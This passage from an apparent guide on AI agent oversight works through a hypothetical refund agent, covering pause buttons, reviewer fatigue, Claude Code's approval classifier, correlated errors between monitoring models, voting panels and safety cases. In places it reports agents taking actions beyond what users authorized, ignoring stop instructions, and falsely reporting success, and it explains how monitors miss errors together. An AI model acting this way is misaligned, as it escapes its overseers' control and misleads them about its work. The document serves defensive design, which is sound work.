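The button acts on the payment service because a malfunctioning agent may not follow an instruction to stop. The automatic pause follows IMDA's advice to deny actions by default when human supervisors are unreachable.

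Suppose a fault makes the agent pay just under half of all valid refunds twice. The total stays below the hourly cap, but the retailer loses about $6,250 an hour. The comparison detects the fault within an hour. If nobody answers the alert, the agent stops 30 minutes later, after losing about $9,400, well below the $50,000 limit. A fault that costs less than $1,000 an hour would not trigger the alert, but it would take more than 50 hours to reach the limit, so a daily comparison with a lower threshold can catch it.

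A false alarm delays about 250 refunds an hour, which is a minor harm by comparison. One person should therefore be able to pause the agent without needing permission or having to justify it afterwards. Restarting the agent is riskier, so the team should do it only once someone has found the cause. If finding the cause takes more than an hour, the fallback takes over.

### Approving out of habit

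Human approval is a common override for coding agents, but it can stop working without anyone noticing. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users before running many commands. In its newer auto mode, a separate model called a classifier checks commands and blocks the ones it labels dangerous. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for several subscription plans and published a comparison with human approval in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

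Users had been approving 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one request showed the tester a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

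The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often one caught what the other missed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers added very little protection beyond the classifier. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier stopped alone.

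Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time. Those who saw it after 50 or more requests blocked it about 5% of the time, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a likely reason, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

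The setting was also artificial. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been destroyed, and some may have assumed the test environment was safe. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. A developer protecting a real company's data might well block more than 14%, though probably not 89%.

The experiment measures only missed dangers, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives some idea of the false alarms. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier version missed far more on deliberately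 ambiguous tasks.

Data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This is probably both because people read a plan, since it describes what they want done, and because plans more often need changes. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, but the figures at least show that users don't accept everything the agent proposes.

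### What keeps reviewers attentive

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review the research and argue that overseeing agents wears down the skills that oversight requires. They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are to step in.

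In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect outside the laboratory by following 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for open-source projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments on the code fell by 22%. The people who became more approving also tended to comment less. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. But the agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality, so the reviewers may have been responding reasonably to better code.

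Giving users better information is probably the easiest improvement. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request gave the user too little information to judge it. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in current products show only the raw command on a single line.

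*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that first runs a command in a sandbox and reports its effects. In one test, a database update that the user had asked for also deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, which was enough to block the command. Reports were typically about 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the full record. The approver in the study was automated, so the results don't show how much the reports would help a person, but a short list of effects should be easier for anyone to check. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests also showing whether the action can be undone.

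Mitchell and colleagues list other remedies. Reviewers can record their own decision before seeing the agent's, which keeps them from anchoring on it. They can take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI. Organizations can also avoid rewarding reviewers for speed. People may resist some of these measures, since early evidence suggests that users like a system less when it is designed to reduce their reliance on it.

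The retailer can check whether such measures work by planting errors. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent, because a low rate may signal that they are approving automatically. But it may also mean that the agent is usually right. If managers plant 10 wrong claims a day among the real ones for 20 days, and reviewers catch 120 of the 200, their detection rate is about 60%, give or take 7 percentage points. The payment service must reject every planted claim, so that no money is paid out if reviewers miss one. Reviewers should know that managers plant claims, because secret monitoring could easily turn into a way to punish them.

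### How many cases people can review

Suppose the retailer employs three reviewers, one on each eight-hour shift, and that checking a case the agent has prepared takes two minutes. Together they can handle

3 × 480 minutes ÷ 2 minutes = 720 cases a day.

If the agent refers 5% of its 10,000 daily requests, they receive 500 cases, which leaves some room. Then a courier's tracking system fails. The agent can no longer confirm deliveries, so it refers every claim about a missing parcel, and the share rises to 30%. Now 3,000 cases arrive each day, and the backlog grows by

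3,000 − 720 = 2,280 a day.

After three days, 6,840 customers are waiting. If the reviewers take the oldest cases first, the last of them waits another nine and a half days. Even after referrals return to 500 a day, the backlog shrinks by only 220 cases a day, so clearing it takes a month.

Management may instead tell the reviewers to keep up. At 3,000 cases a day, they would have 29 seconds for each and would probably approve nearly everything. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire as they receive more cases and finds that sending them more can make a system less safe. This result comes from a model rather than a study of people, but it holds whenever the extra cases take enough attention away from the dangerous ones.

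The normal margin is also easily lost. If one reviewer is ill, capacity falls to 480 cases, below the usual 500. The same happens if reviewers take three minutes per case because they record their own decision first, so the retailer would need a fourth reviewer to adopt that remedy.

Hiring for a 30% day would take 13 reviewers, most of whom would have little to do the rest of the year. Because the extra cases share one cause, it would cost less to have a manager handle them with a single decision. The manager could hold all missing-parcel claims until tracking returns and tell those customers about the delay. If tracking stays down, the manager could pay small claims without it, up to a fixed total.

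### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the surge in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for an answer in the middle of already crowded streets.

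*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), a Voice of San Francisco report on a March 2026 city hearing, gives a total of 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes each among the just over 800 cars that entered the area. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars. If it had the same number in December and all of them had worked on San Francisco, simultaneous requests from 800 cars would have left each assistant with about 11 cars to handle.

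The phone line for emergency services was overloaded too. City staff called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, says people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo eventually suspended its service.

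Koopman, who had analysed the Cruise collision, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's account supports his view. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and after the blackout it began adapting them to the size of its fleet.

Waymo's main fix is that it can now tell all its cars about a regional power outage, so they don't have to contact an assistant at every dark traffic light. One decision replaces thousands of separate answers, as it would for the retailer's missing parcels.

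The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that answering requests in a poor order could have added to the delays caused by the staff shortage. Some cars were blocking others, so freeing the right one first could have helped several.

Cruise's car moved before anyone could advise it, whereas Waymo's cars waited for advice that came too late. A car that asks for help therefore needs a rule for what to do when no answer comes. For example, it could pull over before the junction if that is safe. Companies also need to know how many requests to expect, but outsiders can't check whether they have enough staff to answer them. In Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Senator Markey says that none of the seven companies he questioned disclosed how often remote assistants intervene.

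### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for the systems it classes as high-risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page says that providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to this task must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
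- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

The measures must be proportionate to the risk and to the system's autonomy. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organization that uses it. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum can be exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate.

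Amendments adopted in 2026, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, delayed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in use by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

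Article 14 covers much of what an override needs, including information and the ability to stop the system. It sets no minimum time per case and no maximum number of cases per reviewer, so a company could train its reviewers about automation bias and still give them 29 seconds per decision. A regulator might well find such oversight ineffective, but the article leaves that to judgement. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and working context as causes of the bias. Article 14 also lets the overseer reverse a decision, but doesn't itself give the person affected a way to appeal.

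### Does approval mostly shift the blame?

A critic could say that an approval step mainly changes who is held responsible for an error. Mitchell and colleagues observe that oversight is left almost entirely to users, who mostly lack the means to do it well. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a warning that too many people see oversight as a "panacea". For example, the retailer's rushed reviewers would approve bad refunds, and the log would show a reviewer's name next to each one.

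Asking reviewers for approval less often, a common remedy for fatigue, may not be enough. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who saw the dangerous command early, before they could have been very tired, approved it about 83% of the time. Reviewers also get little practice when requests are rare.

The best reason to keep some approvals is that people have information the system lacks. In most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For instance, a user who had asked the agent to "clean up" some code had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. If an approval request states plainly what will happen, the user can say in seconds whether they consent. Asking after an irreversible action is too late. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves,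 and IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions.

The retailer would therefore leave ordinary refunds to software checks and caps. A person would have to approve any refund above $500, any increase in the caps, and any change to the returns policy that the agent reads. The last two are rare, but a mistake in either could affect thousands of payments. There are about 40 valid refunds above $500 a day, so each reviewer has time to check the warehouse record and the customer's history, and can refuse a request without missing a target.

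The retailer can then use the planted claims to measure how much protection this provides. If reviewers catch 60% of wrong $2,000 claims, each one that reaches them costs the retailer $800 on average. If they catch only 14%, the average cost rises to $1,720, and the retailer should add a check that doesn't depend on the reviewers, such as paying only after the warehouse has inspected the item.

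## Keeping safeguards from failing together

If reviewers miss 40% of wrong claims and a warehouse inspection misses 10%, only 4% should get past both. This assumes that a claim that fools the reviewers is no more likely than other wrong claims to fool the inspectors. If the same clever fakes fool both, as many as 10% could get through. Two safeguards can therefore catch few more errors than the better one alone, even when each works as well as its tests suggest.

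### Layers of protection analysis

The chemical industry does this multiplication with a standard method called *layers of protection analysis* (LOPA). According to *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020), the Center for Chemical Process Safety and companies such as Dow developed it in the 1990s. AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, dates the first book on it to 2001. British fuel depots adopted it after 2005, when a petrol tank at Buncefield overflowed and the vapour exploded.

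The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how often each cause of the accident arises.
2. Multiply by the chance that each independent safeguard misses it.
3. Add up the results for all causes and compare the total with a target.
4. If the total is too high, improve a safeguard or add one.

Suppose the refund agent develops two systematic errors a year that would each pass the $50,000 loss limit if nothing stopped them. The retailer has two checks, a second model that reviews decisions and an hourly comparison with other records, and each misses 10% of such errors. The expected number of uncaught errors is

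2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02 a year,

or one in 50 years. If the retailer's target is no more than one in 25 years, the design passes. The 10% refers to kinds of error. A check that can't detect a misread deadline will usually miss every payment made under it.

Chambers applies the method to a fuel tank. Workers fill a tank 50 times a year and choose the wrong one in 1 fill out of 200, or 0.25 times a year. An explosion also requires delayed ignition (a chance of 0.8) and calm weather (0.03), and three safeguards have to fail (0.1 each): an alarm, an operator's check of the fuel level and an automatic shut-off. This gives

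0.25 × 0.8 × 0.03 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000006 explosions a year.

Adding four other causes brings the total to about 0.000022, while the target is 0.0000001. The site therefore needs another safeguard that fails no more than 1 time in 219. An analyst who considered only the worst single cause would have accepted one that fails 1 time in 60.

Another cause is a stuck fuel gauge. The alarm gets its reading from that gauge, so Chambers assumes that the alarm always fails when the gauge is stuck.

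Real studies have been less careful. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, describe problems that the British regulator found in the depots' own analyses. In one analysis, a second operator confirmed the first operator's reading. The analysts gave each an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and multiplied the two to get 1 in a million. But people who work together at one site often make related mistakes, and according to the official guidance, a second operator sometimes adds nothing. Other analysts counted an alarm as a safeguard without specifying who would respond or how they would stop the fuel. By the same reasoning, the retailer's alert counts as a safeguard only if a shift leader answers it and the pause button works.

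### When both checks have the same blind spot

Suppose that in 5% of cases both of the retailer's checks miss the error for the same reason, such as an ambiguous sentence in the returns policy. Each check still misses 10% of errors overall, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

Let *q* be the chance that a check misses an error in the other 95% of cases. Then

0.05 + 0.95 × *q* = 0.10, so *q* = 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.0526.

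In those cases the checks fail independently, so both miss with probability *q*². Over all cases, both miss with probability

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526² ≈ 0.0526.

That is 5.3% instead of 1%. With two errors a year, about 0.105 a year go uncaught, or one every 9.5 years. The design no longer meets its target, and most of the obvious improvements hardly help:

| Checks | Share of errors that all of them miss | One uncaught error every |
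|---|---|---|
| Two independent checks | 1.0% | 50 years |
| Two with the shared blind spot | 5.3% | 9.5 years |
| The same two, improved to miss 6% each | 5.0% | 10 years |
| Three with the shared blind spot | 5.0% | 10 years |
| Two with the blind spot, plus an independent third that misses 30% | 1.6% | 32 years |

The shared cause of failure accounts for nearly all the remaining risk, so a mediocre independent check reduces that risk more than a good one that misses the same errors.

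The *beta factor* is engineers' term for the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. Here it is 50%, which would be high for hardware. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. They suggested values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with the 5% to 7% assumed in an industry handbook. Even a beta factor of 12% would cut the retailer's 50 years to 25.

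### Where shared causes come from

Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, separates the root cause of a failure from the *coupling factor*, the property that exposes several parts to the same cause. Looking for coupling factors, he writes, means looking for similarities, such as the same software, staff, procedures or location. The retailer might find these:

- The agent and the model that reviews it learned from similar text, so both read an ambiguous deadline the same way.
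- Both take the order system's "returned" status as proof that an item has arrived, although the status appears when the customer prints a label.
- The agent and its monitoring run in one cloud account, so a single wrong permission change can disable both.
- Every alert goes to the same shift leader, who may already have 3,000 referred cases waiting.

### How often models make the same mistake

The first of these is hard to judge by inspection, but several studies have measured it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

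Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Using a strong model from another vendor to check the agent may therefore provide less protection than it seems to.

Multiple-choice questions can contain one especially tempting wrong answer, which may raise the agreement. But later studies found shared errors in other tasks too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three providers, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between three models' errors in predicting share prices, so the three together provided about as much independent information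 as one model.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that connects such correlations to the retailer's problem. If two checks miss errors with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, both miss with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

Two checks that each miss 10% of errors will both miss a fraction 0.01 + 0.09*ρ* of them, where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. The 5.3% in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. At that level, the retailer's checks would both miss 4.5% of errors, and one error would get past both every 11 years. The invented example is therefore not especially pessimistic for two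 checks that both rely on language models.

Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether pairing models from different families helps. They had 15 open models judge true and false claims, and read the judgements from the models' internal activity in two ways. With one method, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose slightly. The benefit is so small because the formula also depends on the individual error rates, and a less correlated checker may also be less accurate.

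*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) likewise found that an auditing model from a different family than the judge shared no fewer errors with it than one from the same family. Replacing the judge with a team of models gained 10 points where their errors overlapped least and 3 points where they overlapped most. The study compared only six set-ups, but the results suggest measuring the overlap instead of inferring it from the vendor.

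Measuring shared errors normally requires cases with known answers. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial substitute: asking about a claim and its opposite separately. The retailer could ask both models whether an item came back before the deadline, and later whether it came back after. If both models answer yes to both questions, the retailer knows they share an error without looking up the date. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors this way, depending on the dataset. The method wouldn't reveal an error if both models misread the deadline consistently across the two questions.

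### What independence costs

A check can differ from the agent in four ways, each of which removes one of the retailer's shared causes:

| What differs | Independent version | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A program calculates the deadline from dates | Someone has to update the program whenever the policy changes |
| Evidence | The check uses the warehouse's scan of the item | The retailer needs another data connection, and refunds wait for the scan |
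| Permissions | The check runs in a separate account that the agent can't change | Staff maintain a second account, with its own credentials to protect |
| Power to stop | The check can make the payment service reject the agent's credential | A false alarm delays about 250 valid refunds an hour |

Using safeguards that work by different methods is a long-standing practice outside AI. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern with digital controls is that identical copies all contain the same software fault. The established defence is to use controls with different designs.

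Even then, two methods can share a mistake. If a manager explains the return deadline wrongly to both the person who writes the agent's policy and the programmer who writes the check, the policy and the check will contain the same error. The programmer should work from the original policy decision, and someone else should test the result on real cases.

The retailer doesn't need all four differences for every check. The $500 payment cap already uses a different method and is outside the agent's control. The second model that reviews decisions may not differ from the agent in any of the four ways, so improving it is a better use of money.

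### How an error passes between agents

A common cause disables several safeguards at once. In a *cascade*, one failure triggers the next. Teams of agents are prone to cascades because each agent works from what the previous one wrote.

A customer writes to the retailer's team of reading, policy and paying agents, "I sent it back on 3 March." The reading agent records "returned: 3 March". The policy agent receives only that record, compares it with a deadline of 5 March and approves the refund. The paying agent receives the approved refund and pays it. An auditor would find three records that agree, but all three rest on one sentence from the customer, and the parcel may never have been sent.

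The customer's claim was treated as fact from the first handoff, because the form dropped its source. A boundary between agents interrupts the cascade if the receiving side checks the claim against evidence that did not come through the previous agent. A third model that reads only the completed form would not help, because it would have no such evidence. Instead, the form could label the date "stated by customer", and ordinary software could require a warehouse scan before the policy agent can approve.

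In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) build such a boundary for agents that change cloud systems. An agent can propose a change, but only a separate gate can carry it out. Separate models review the proposal in sandboxes, and the control software gives them the current state of the system directly, so they don't depend on the proposer's description. Errors can still spread through the proposer's evidence and reasoning, which the reviewers also read. A persuasive mistake or hidden instruction in that material could influence all of them.

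### When voting helps

Instead of adding a different kind of check, the retailer could ask several models the same question and take the majority answer. Take the 1,000 damage claims a day, of which a single model gets 6% wrong. If three such models made independent errors, the majority would be wrong with probability

3 × 0.06² × 0.94 + 0.06³ ≈ 0.010,

so wrong decisions would fall from 60 a day to about 10. But suppose 4% of the claims come with AI-generated photographs that fool all three. Each model then gets about 2.1% of the other claims wrong, and the majority is wrong on about 41 claims. The retailer pays for three models and still makes two thirds of the errors.

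More voters soon stop helping. A common estimate of how many independent votes *k* correlated voters are worth is

*k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*].

Kohli's nine models are worth only 2.2 independent ones. According to *Odds Law* (2026), even a correlation of 0.1 makes a thousand voters worth only about ten. The paper also shows that a majority vote still converges on the truth as voters are added, provided that shared causes never push the voters' chance of being right below one half. The fake photographs do push it below one half, so adding voters would not help there.

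A vote among models also cannot find an answer that none of them gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths questions, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them (5.2%). The rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models was less than half that. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 questions, but pairwise correlations can understate how often every model fails, so a company should count those cases directly.

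Voting can even be less accurate than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model alone on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

That comparison is a little unfair to voting, because a company may not know in advance which model is best, and voting can protect it from choosing a poor one. Kohli's models judged whether one sentence followed from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The panel scored 72.0%, about the same as the best model's 71.8%, while the average model scored 67.5%.

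He and Yu report the most favourable result. In 600 trials with unsafe changes to cloud systems, an agent checking its own proposal approved 18.5% of the changes. A panel of identical models approved 21.0%, and a panel of different models approved 0.3%. The mixed panel took a median of 1.5 to 4.1 seconds, depending on the risk, and wrongly rejected 3.1% of safe changes.

Model diversity explains only part of that gap. Every member of the identical panel was the same small model, while the mixed panel included two leading models. The mixed panel's members also had specialist roles, such as security or backups, and some could veto a change. With generic roles, the mixed panel approved 14.8%. The specialists' instructions may also have suited the scenarios unusually well, because the scenarios came from templates. When the researchers simulated fully correlated failures, unsafe approvals rose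 to 8.4%.

Voting therefore seems most useful when the models are about equally good and their mistakes are scattered, or when each looks for something different. The retailer also has to choose how many votes to require. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that correlation between the models' errors can change which threshold costs least, so the retailer should compare a simple majority with unanimity on past claims before choosing.

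### Too many layers

Every added layer can fail in its own way and can block valid work. If five checks each wrongly block 1% of valid refunds, independently, together they block 4.9%. This affects 294 customers a day and takes about 15 hours of staff time.

Agreement between layers can also create false confidence. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. A manager who treated unanimous answers as certain would accept a wrong answer about one time in eleven.

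People may also become less careful when they know there is another check. Chambers and Pearson list "over reliance on others" among the reasons why operators' reliability varies. Suppose the retailer adds a model that misses half of all wrong claims, and the reviewers start to trust it. If the reviewers' miss rate rises from 40% to 86%, 0.5 × 0.86 = 43% of wrong claims get through, compared with 40% before the retailer added the model.

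LOPA partly addresses this by limiting the credit an analyst can give a safeguard. In Chambers's example, the analyst must assume that the alarm fails at least 1 time in 10, however reliable the site believes it is, because it doesn't meet the standard for safety equipment. The retailer could likewise assume that every check misses at least 10% of errors until it has evidence that the check does better. A check that shares its model, data and reviewer with an existing one would get no credit. If it also blocks valid refunds, the retailer should remove it.

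## Comparing designs and arguing that one is safe enough

The retailer has more possible safeguards than it should use together, and it can compare combinations before building any of them. One established way to do this is the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), which Rick Kazman, Mark Klein and Paul Clements of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute described in 2000. People who will build, run or pay for the system write short scenarios and rank them by importance and difficulty. Reviewers then trace the highest-ranked scenarios through each candidate design.

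A scenario needs enough detail for a reviewer to trace what happens. "The system copes with policy errors" is too vague. Given "on Friday at 6 p.m. the agent starts paying 83 late returns an hour", a reviewer can work out how much the retailer has lost by the time payments stop.

While tracing, the reviewers look for *sensitivity points*, which are choices or quantities that strongly affect one result. They also look for *tradeoff points*, where a choice improves one result and makes another worse.

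### Three designs for the refund agent

Suppose the retailer is considering these designs:

- **Full approval.** The agent prepares every decision, and a person confirms or corrects it.
- **Capped automation.** The agent pays and declines by itself. Refunds pause if any claim type exceeds 1.5 times its normal hourly total, or if all refunds exceed $330,000 in 24 hours.
- **Tiered release.** The same caps apply. Software pays for returned goods at once if the warehouse recorded them before the deadline. Other approved refunds wait 24 hours. The 500 cases a day that the agent is least sure of go to a person.

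Tiered release resembles the approval gate that Huang and Zhou describe, in which rules block some actions, allow others and leave the rest to a person. They warn that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain.

The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- The agent handles 10,000 requests a day, spread evenly. It wrongly pays 40 claims and wrongly declines 60, at $50 each.
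- In every design, a person must approve refunds above $500, of which about 40 a day are valid.
- Staff take two minutes to check a prepared case and three to decide one afresh. They cost $30 an hour.
- Staff correct 60% of the wrong decisions they check and add no mistakes of their own.
- Half of the agent's errors are among the 500 cases it is least sure of.
- Under full approval, shift leaders look at the corrections every eight hours. In the other designs, staff decide 100 of the previous day's approvals afresh every morning, including weekends.
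- Stopping payments takes an hour after someone finds an error. The caps act at once.

| | Full approval | Capped automation | Tiered release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time per day | 333 hours | 7 hours | 24 hours |
| Staff cost per day | $10,000 | $210 | $710 |
| Wrong payments on an ordinary day | $800 | $2,000 | $1,400 |
| Valid claims declined per day | 24 | 60 | 42 |
| Wait for a valid refund | Until a reviewer is free | Almost none | Almost none for about 3,600 customers, a day for most others |
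| Agent misreads the deadline ($4,167 an hour) | $15,000 | $3,750 | Nothing |
| Agent pays for 20 delivered parcels an hour ($1,000 an hour) | $3,600 | $25,000 | $1,000 |
| Misprinted policy misleads both staff and software ($4,167 an hour) | $100,000 a day until someone finds it | $3,750 | $3,750 |

Full approval costs $10,000 a day in wages and prevents $3,000 of ordinary errors. It is also the only design that doesn't cap the loss when a misprinted policy misleads the staff. The share of errors that reviewers catch is a sensitivity point here. If reviewers caught only 14%, about the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked, the misread deadline would cost $32,250.

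The caps limit the loss from the misprinted policy only if nobody overrides them. Staff who trust the misprint will find nothing wrong with the refunds and may raise the caps.

Tiered release costs $500 a day more in wages than capped automation and prevents $1,500 of errors. That result depends on a guess about how many of the agent's 100 errors are in the 500 referred cases. Tiered release breaks even if about 17 are. If the agent's confidence predicted errors no better than chance, five would be.

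The 24-hour hold is a tradeoff point, because it reduces losses by making customers wait. Tracing the parcel error suggests a better version, in which the retailer could release each day's waiting refunds together once the morning sample shows no problem. Customers would then wait about 12 hours on average, plus the time the check takes, and the parcel error would cost nothing.

The table does not count delayed refunds as a loss. A retailer that cares most about fast refunds could reasonably choose capped automation, since that design's worst loss in these scenarios is half the limit.

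### Do these patterns improve outcomes?

The table follows from its assumptions, so it can't show how real combinations of safeguards perform. *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (Huang, Ru and colleagues, 2026) reports industrial cases and controlled experiments on this question.

An agent that configured payroll systems at Shanghai Dongfang Yiteng could choose plausible actions, but an identifier sometimes changed between steps or pointed to the wrong record. The company moved the exact values out of the conversation and into ordinary program storage, and made the steps run in a fixed order. At Chengdu Xuansu, an agent published online maps. The server sometimes reported success while users received an error message or a blank image, so the team added a check that requests the map as a user would. These accounts show why engineers wanted the safeguards, but they are weak evidence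 of how well the safeguards work because neither gives error rates before and after the change.

For the experiments, the researchers built three small systems and ran each through 12 scenarios, most of them with deliberate faults. They could switch on checks of information, such as whether this is the right record, and controls on execution, such as retries and protection against repeated actions. Each cell shows how many scenarios the system handled correctly, either by finishing the job or by properly refusing, followed by how many it wrongly reported as a success:

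| Safeguards | Business records | Shared files | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 / 8 | 2 / 5 | 1 / 8 |
| Information checks only | 6 / 6 | 6 / 2 | 4 / 1 |
| Execution controls only | 6 / 4 | 7 / 5 | 2 / 10 |
| Both | 11 / 1 | 11 / 1 | 11 / 1 |

The map system reported more false successes with execution controls alone than with no safeguards. Retries got it past a temporary publishing fault, and it then reported success on an unchecked map.

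Even with both kinds of safeguard, every system failed the scenario in which a trusted record was wrong. The safeguards also added work when nothing went wrong. For example, a normal update of a business record took five operations instead of two.

These results show that the safeguards can work, but they don't predict success rates in real use. The researchers chose faults that the safeguards were meant to handle, and they ran the tests without a language model. The ten variants of each scenario always gave the same result, so the 2,160 runs amount to evidence from 36 scenarios.

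Huang and colleagues also distinguish the claim that a safeguard works from the claim that a method for choosing safeguards leads engineers to build better systems. If the retailer shows that its daily cap stops a costly error, that is good evidence for the cap. But it doesn't show that engineers using a catalogue of patterns would think of the cap, or that engineers with an ordinary checklist would miss it.

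To test the second claim, the researchers propose giving engineers the same tasks and budget, along with a conventional checklist, a plain list of patterns, or the same patterns organized by the researchers' method. They suggest starting with about 24 engineers but have not run the study. They note that earlier experiments on design patterns in ordinary software found both benefits and drawbacks.

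The choice of score can also affect which design looks best. The researchers rescored an older test of six ways to extract legal obligations from a document. The leading design had scored 0.64 out of 1. When they removed one part of the scoring formula, its score fell to 0.29, below the simplest design's 0.43.

### A safety case for the $50,000 limit

Once the retailer has chosen a design, it needs to explain why the design is safe enough. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks that claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. It should also state what would prove the argument wrong, which safety engineers call a *defeater*.

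Suppose the retailer picks tiered release, with the waiting refunds released each morning. A short safety case might read:

**Claim.** No single incident costs the retailer more than $50,000 in wrongful refunds. An incident includes every wrongful refund with the same cause.

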